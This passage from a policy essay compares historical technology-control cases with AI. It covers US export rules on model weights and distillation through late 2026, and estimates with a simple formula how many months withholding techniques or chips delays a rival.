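The jet engine was also the only case in which Bucy's group found that companies kept their know-how to themselves. The group attributed this to the small number of suppliers, long development times and the large investment required, although a recent incident had made it doubt that the restraint would last. These conditions also make the hardware hard to obtain, because a government has few manufacturers to persuade and a rival that loses access cannot quickly build an alternative.

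### The machine at the centre of a chip factory

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuit pattern onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most advanced ones, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. EUV machines are the clearest modern example of what the Bucy report called keystone equipment, because a factory without one gets much less out of its other tools when making the most advanced chips.

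Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when the work involves no American equipment. Bucy's group had already warned in 1976 that Americans might work as consultants for factories in Communist countries without realising that export law covered what they taught.

In the newest and least certain case, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The greatest difficulty was the optics, which ASML buys from a single German supplier, Zeiss.

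Controls on selling the machine have held so far, but people who knew how to build it have taken that knowledge with them. Almost two decades passed between ASML's first prototype and the first commercial chips made with its machines. The Chinese team's prototype produces light but is still far from printing reliably every day. If the team succeeds by 2030, it will have taken about five years, which would suggest that experienced people and proof that the task is possible save a lot of time. If it fails, the reason will probably be that its engineers understand some parts but cannot make them well enough.

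### What made a technology easier to withhold

Know-how was easiest to protect when few people had it. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States was best at controlling the technology in its secret weapons, because a small and clearly identified group held it. A major breakthrough is easier to protect than ordinary improvements because few people understand it at first and its owners know it is valuable. Once many companies use a technology and improve it a little every day, followers narrow the gap regardless of the controls, through their own work and whatever gradually becomes public.

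Publication makes the next step much easier for rivals. The physics behind the atomic bomb was already widely known in the 1940s, and no government could have made it secret again. The methods for casting, machining and assembling the parts remained secret. People learned these skills by practice, which also made them the hardest to write down, so secrecy and tacitness often protected the same knowledge. Fuchs could give the Soviets only documents, so he passed on much less than a team of experienced engineers would have.

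Hardware was easiest to withhold when it had few suppliers and new ones took years to establish, as with uranium for the Soviets and EUV machines for China. Basic centrifuges were harder to withhold, since Kemp found that nearly all states could make them without controlled materials. A ban on special parts therefore works only if ordinary parts cannot do the job, and they are more likely to do it as the rival's industry improves.

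The cases also show that withholding equipment slows the growth of know-how, because people can learn tacit skills only by working with the equipment. Soviet technicians gained experience from every large Western computer they were allowed to run, and weapons designers developed their judgement largely through tests. Owners of large AI clusters learn to run them through the same kind of practice.

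### How far AI resembles these cases

AI know-how leaks more easily than most of the knowledge in these five cases. Researchers publish many ideas in papers, often with the code. Someone who reads a paper on plutonium casting must still carry out the steps by hand, while anyone with a suitable computer can run a published program. Less of the knowledge is therefore tacit, though engineers still need to know which steps to choose and what to do when a large run goes wrong.

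The tacit part also shrinks over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with an unusual talent for it, but companies later built the procedure into machines that ordinary staff can use. Similar changes happen quickly in AI. Skills that only a few teams had a few years ago, such as dividing a model among thousands of chips, are now partly built into free software, including the Nvidia package that ByteDance improved.

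Bucy's group believed that a finished product reveals little about how to make it, but this is only partly true of AI models. A rival can distil a model by training another on its answers, which is impossible with a jet engine. A thief who copies a model's weights can also run as many copies as their chips allow, whereas stealing an engine yields only one engine. Neither distillation nor theft teaches much about how to train the next model, so copying a product is still separate from acquiring the skill to make it, as it was in the 1940s.

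AI chips look more like EUV machines than like centrifuges, since only a few companies design and make them and a new supplier needs years to catch up. They are also close to keystone equipment for a developer, because anyone with money can buy most of the other things a developer needs. But chips are easier to divert than an EUV machine, which fills a large room and needs its manufacturer's engineers to keep it running. A smuggler can carry a server full of chips across a border, and a developer can rent one without moving it.

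The same delay also sets a follower back further in AI because the field changes so fast. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a two-year delay leaves a follower with 1/144 of the leader's effective compute, whereas a two-year delay to the Soviet bomb meant that Stalin got the same bomb slightly later. But the measured lag of Chinese AI models is only four to seven months, far shorter than any historical lag in the table. The historical cases do not show whether this is because AI know-how spreads much more easily than bomb-making or turbofan design did, because the chip controls have not yet taken full effect, or both.

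These cases are also poor evidence of how often such efforts succeed, because of how they were selected. The Soviet bomb is famous because a rival obtained one of the best-guarded secrets of the century. If another government gave up on a weapon because it could not get the right parts or people, historians may have no record of the decision, which would make controls look weaker than they are. Cases such as the jet engine bias the record the other way, since writers chose them to explain why a rising power was slow.

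Every estimate of a delay also depends on a guess about what would have happened without the restriction, and informed people can guess badly. In mid-1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, according to MiGFlug, but the Soviets tested one within weeks. That error of about four years is at least twice the one to two years that historians now think spies saved the Soviet program.

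## What each answer implies for restricting ideas as well as chips

If know-how can replace chips, a rival can get around restrictions that cover only chips. If know-how mainly makes chips more valuable, a rival with few chips gains less from a new technique, so limiting its chips already achieves much of what restricting ideas would. The value of restricting ideas as well also depends on which ideas a government can withhold, and for how long. Most such measures come from American law, which covers few of the techniques that developers use to train models.

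### Know-how controls in December 2026

| Measure | What it restricts | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Theft of recipes, code and documents | In force |
| Laboratory security | Whatever a company chooses to guard | Mostly voluntary |
| Export rules on technology | Know-how tied to a listed product | In force, but most training techniques fall outside |
| Rules on foreign staff | Sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States | In force, with the same gap |
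| 2025 control on model weights | Exports of the most advanced closed models | Never enforced, withdrawn in November 2026 |
| Penalties for distillation | Chinese companies that copy American models | Threatened in July, not used by mid-October |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillation by foreign companies | Not passed by mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Nothing directly; it would create voluntary standards against distillation | Sent to a House committee in October |

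Trade-secret law punishes the theft of know-how but does not stop others from learning it legally. An owner can sue over stolen files, and prosecutors can bring charges, as they did against Linwei Ding. But the law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it lets competitors discover the same technique independently or work it out from a product they obtained honestly. Engineers who change jobs can take their general skills with them.

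Companies largely decide for themselves how well to guard their work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but it lets them choose the level of security.

### Why export law misses most techniques

Export law looks more promising, because it covers "technology" and software as well as goods. In a 2026 paper, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined when such rules reach AI algorithms, training data and models. Many countries base their rules on lists they agree through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. These rules cover technology only if it is "required" for a listed product to reach the performance that got the product listed. They cover software only if it is on the list itself or is "specially designed or modified" for a listed product.

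A general learning algorithm has so many uses that it would usually fail the first of these tests, even if the model built with it were on the list. Training data that an arms manufacturer collects and labels for one weapon is much easier to classify. The rules therefore work best for narrow military systems and worst for the general techniques behind large language models.

They also generally exempt basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. American law similarly exempts published information and research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. So once a laboratory publishes a recipe, anyone else may export it.

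Governments can use "catch-all" controls on unlisted items, but SIPRI explains that these apply to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or to military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. China is not under a UN embargo, but US rules go further and class it as an arms-embargoed country.

Restrictions on ideas are harder to enforce than restrictions on chips. Files cross borders without going through customs, so investigators may need digital forensics to prove that anyone sent them. Some researchers also do not realise that they are exporters. SIPRI recommends clearer guidance and new list entries for specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. It warns that governments cannot control every widely useful model or data set without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

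The rules on foreign staff have the same gap. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, and the company may need a licence. The rule matters a great deal in chip design, but Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, finds that American controls on AI software cover only niche models with closed weights. A company can therefore usually explain a training recipe to a foreign colleague without a licence.

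Cremean thinks that many controls on AI software would not work, and that this is why American agencies have imposed so few. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires them to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American development, and how well it would limit the technology's spread. All three factors weigh against controlling a widely published algorithm.

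### Weights and distillation

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced models' weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). According to LexBlog, a legal commentary site, the rule would have required a licence to export weights trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country, with a presumption of refusal. The law firm King & Spalding adds that the rule did not cover smaller closed models or any models with open weights.

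In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also limits rented chips, formally cancelled it on 19 November. Morrison Foerster notes that this deleted the export category for model weights. The Bureau lists "algorithmic theft" among the things a hostile country could do with advanced models, but its remedy is to limit the chips those models need.

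Officials can still act against a particular model. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Customers lost access to the models while the controls were in place, but Anthropic kept the techniques behind them.

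A permanent licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Requiring researchers to get permission to publish a paper would raise the problem more directly, because a paper is plainly speech.

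Most current activity concerns distillation. Distillation is not illegal in itself, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in the article, found that distillation has spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique but were open to acting on cases of intellectual-property theft.

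That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction companies that distil covertly and on an industrial scale, and to add them to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export to organisations on this list. By mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A listing would mostly restrict access to American goods, so it would be a smaller penalty for a developer that already cannot buy Nvidia's best chips.

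Zhou reports that Anthropic no longer lets users edit the conversation history in ways that expose the model's reasoning, and that it has separated its models more strictly from one another. These changes make direct copying harder, but Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that it is still difficult to stop a developer from buying other people's conversations with a model.

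In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models. These include data-labelling companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A developer that buys expert answers from them can obtain some of what it would otherwise get through distillation, without breaking any company's terms of service.

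Congress has not yet agreed on what to forbid. The AI Cyber Defense Act would give a federal standards agency 180 days to define a "distillation attack" and write voluntary standards (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). In a student opinion piece, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), Hansen supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, arguing that a longer American lead would allow more time to develop models safely.

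The bills closest to passing concern hardware. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips or renting them remotely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the details may change.

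### How much time a secret buys

A technique that a leader withholds leaves the rival with 1/M of the effective compute it would otherwise have, where M is the technique's multiplier. The formula used earlier for the lag of Chinese models then gives the delay, with G as the yearly growth of the rival's effective compute:

delay in years = ln(M) / ln(G)

A rival that loses nine-tenths of its chips also has a tenth of the effective compute, so the formula measures restrictions on ideas and restrictions on chips on the same scale. The table gives the delay in months.

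| What the rival loses | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technique worth 1.2× | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A technique worth 4× | 15 | 7 | 4.5 |
| A technique worth 10×, or nine-tenths of its chips | 25 | 12 | 7.5 |

The middle column describes a rival whose chips and techniques each improve a little more than threefold a year. Keeping a technique that gives a fourfold gain secret delays this rival by about seven months, and a tenfold cut in its chips delays it by twelve. Most individual techniques give much less than a fourfold gain, and keeping a typical 1.2× technique secret delays the rival by only a month.

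These figures assume that the technique stays secret. If a rival learns or independently rediscovers a fourfold technique after three months, it gets the full gain at once, so secrecy delays it by at most three months. Limits on chips also erode, through smuggling, rentals and domestic production, but a rival can't get more chips by reading a paper.

For example, OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025. One estimate mentioned earlier equates that kind of advance with about ten times more pretraining compute, which would be equal to a year at G = 10. The method stayed secret for about four months after the preview, though OpenAI had it before the preview.

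A leader also keeps finding new techniques, so a better measure of secrecy is how long the average secret lasts. Suppose techniques improve threefold a year and each leaks after three months. The leader then stays about 1.3 times ahead in know-how (3^0.25), which is worth about six weeks at G = 10. If secrets last a year, the leader stays three times ahead, which is worth nearly six months.

How the multiplier changes with scale determines whether these delays simply add to those from chip controls. In the next table, a chip control cuts a rival from 10 units of compute to 1, and the leader can withhold a technique whose multiplier is 4 for a developer with 1 unit. G is 10 throughout, and the exponents used for the first and last rows (0.25 and −0.25) are invented.

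| Multiplier at 1 unit and at 10 units | Delay from withholding the idea alone | Delay from cutting chips alone | Delay from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with scale: 4 and 7.1 | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| Stays the same: 4 and 4 | 7 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| Shrinks with scale: 4 and 2.2 | 4 months | 9 months | 16 months |

If a technique helps equally at every scale, the delays from restricting chips and withholding the idea add up exactly. If it helps more at larger scale, the controls overlap, because a rival without chips could not have used the idea fully. Withholding it then adds seven months to the delay from the chip control, compared with ten months if the rival had kept its chips. If the technique works best at small scale, withholding it causes a longer delay once chips are scarce, seven months instead of four.

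### Ideas sorted by the scale they need

The formula doesn't include how long a secret will last, which depends heavily on how much compute a rival needs to find the technique independently. The next table sorts ideas by that amount of compute and by how many chips a developer needs to benefit from them.

| | Pays off with few chips | Needs many chips to pay off fully |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to discover** | Rotary encoding, Muon | The Transformer, ZeRO |
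| **Takes large experiments to discover** | Finished weights and model outputs, refined data recipes, records of failed ideas | The Chinchilla recipe, engineering for clusters of 100,000 chips |

Ideas that take little compute to discover and are useful at any scale are the best replacements for chips, since a developer with one server can use them. They are also the hardest to withhold. About half of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue took no more compute to discover than training GPT-2, and a contestant in a public competition found Muon. Thousands of researchers, and now their AI agents, could find such an idea themselves, so a company that keeps one secret will probably not keep it for long. Meanwhile, the company loses whatever it would have learned from others who tested a published version.

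The Transformer took little compute to discover but becomes more valuable with more compute. Secrecy would have been a poor way to protect it, because Google's team needed only eight chips to develop it and others could have done the same. Chip controls reduce what a rival gains from such ideas but don't eliminate it. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer beat the older design by a factor of about eight even in very small models.

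Secrecy helps most when an idea is expensive to find but cheap to use. The clearest cases are finished products of know-how, such as a model's weights. These can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but a thief can run them on a few servers, and others can distill the model without the weights by training another model on its answers. The withdrawn control on weights covered such products, as does the current effort against distillation.

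Restrictions on ideas would also need to cover records of failed experiments. A list of the changes that failed in OpenAI's trial runs for GPT-4.5 would save a rival from repeating many of those experiments. It would most help a rival with few chips, which has the least compute to waste. The list would also be short enough to email or for a departing employee to remember.

A developer without a large cluster can neither invent nor use the engineering for one, so chip controls already restrict that know-how. Keeping it secret is still useful in case the developer gets a large cluster later. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, or Huawei built a cluster of 100,000 chips, a stolen manual for handling failures could save the chips' owner months of lost work.

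The boundaries in the table depend on the rival. Barnett expects the typical new technique in 2028 to take about 1,000 H100s to develop, which is out of reach for a university but not for ByteDance or Alibaba. The largest Chinese companies therefore have enough chips to discover most techniques today. Stricter chip controls would make more techniques hard for them to discover, so secrets would last longer. This gives a government that restricts chips more reason to protect ideas that a rival can use at small scale, which partly offsets the overlap in the earlier calculation.

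### Chips first

Lennart Heim and others at RAND give priority to restricting chips. They argue that the controls can work if the government closes gaps quickly and waits for the effects, and chips are easier to police than ideas. The formula supports this priority, because cutting chips tenfold has the same effect as withholding a technique worth a tenfold gain, and no laboratory is known to have kept a technique of that value to itself for a year.

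The case depends on the controls working as written. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

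According to *The Business Times*, the best argument against stricter controls is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips, a point Huang repeated in his testimony. If Huawei caught up, the United States would lose a large market and its control over China's chip supply. But Beijing is already protecting Huawei by limiting imports of chips that Washington approved, so looser American rules would not restore an open market. The argument is stronger against a new ban on weaker chips that Chinese companies are still allowed to buy.

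Gundlach and colleagues' results give another reason to restrict chips, because limits on compute may also slow the discovery of techniques. They estimate that progress is about 1.3× a year for a developer confined to very small runs and 2.1× for one whose budgets kept growing. At those rates, with G = 10, the first developer falls another 2.5 months behind every year. The rates come from an extreme case, but they show how a constant restriction could have a growing effect.

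A rival short of chips does not have to discover scale-dependent techniques itself. If American laboratories find them and then publish or leak them, the rival gets them without running the experiments, and most of the extra delay from chip restrictions disappears. Anyone who counts on that delay therefore has a reason to protect ideas as well as chips. A limit on compute that applied to everyone would slow American research in the same way.

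### Protecting laboratory secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories were guarding their algorithmic secrets badly. He thought protecting them could give an advantage worth 10 to 100 times more compute. At G = 10, that advantage is a lead of one to two years, as much as a very strict chip control would give.

The current gap is much smaller. Chinese models appear to trail by four to seven months, and that lag includes the effect of having fewer chips, so the secrets that American laboratories now keep cannot give them a much longer lead than that. Leaks may be why the gap is small, as Aschenbrenner could argue, but better security would not stop competitors from distilling models that the laboratories sell to the public or rediscovering techniques that take few chips to find.

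Separating teams, vetting staff and publishing less help keep ideas secret, but they also slow the people who produce them. Many of those people are foreign citizens, whom strict rules might drive to other countries. Suppose tighter security makes the average secret last a year instead of three months, which by the earlier calculation gains the leader a little over four months. If it also slows the leader's progress in techniques by a tenth, the leader loses about 0.6 months a year to a rival that does its own research at the old pace, and the gain is gone after seven or eight years. If progress slows by 30%, the gain lasts about two and a half years.

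Secrecy slows the leading company's own research, but this does less harm to its lead over a rival that mostly copies, because the rival then has less to copy. The harm is also smaller if the company guards only a few things, such as weights, records of large experiments and recipes for frontier runs. These are expensive for a rival to recreate, and most staff do not need all of them to do their work. Keeping every small efficiency improvement secret would slow research more and protect ideas that others will soon find.

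### Guiding research

Sanderson and colleagues doubt that chip controls are enough and want governments to anticipate and perhaps guide algorithmic research. Guidance could range from tracking which techniques are spreading to reviewing papers before publication.

Reviewing papers would require officials to recognise an important idea early. The Transformer first appeared in a paper that mainly reported better machine translation, and a reviewer looking for threats to national security would probably have approved it. A system strict enough to stop such a paper would also stop many harmless ones, and researchers in other countries would keep publishing.

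Tracking algorithmic progress is more practical, and rules based on compute depend on it. The 2025 export control on model weights used a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. If better techniques cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year, then by early 2027 a developer could match a January 2025 model at that threshold with about 10^25 operations, and could have exported the weights without a licence. To keep such a threshold meaningful, an agency would have to measure the rate of progress regularly and lower the threshold to match. Each reduction would bring more companies under the rule, including many whose models were by then far behind the frontier.
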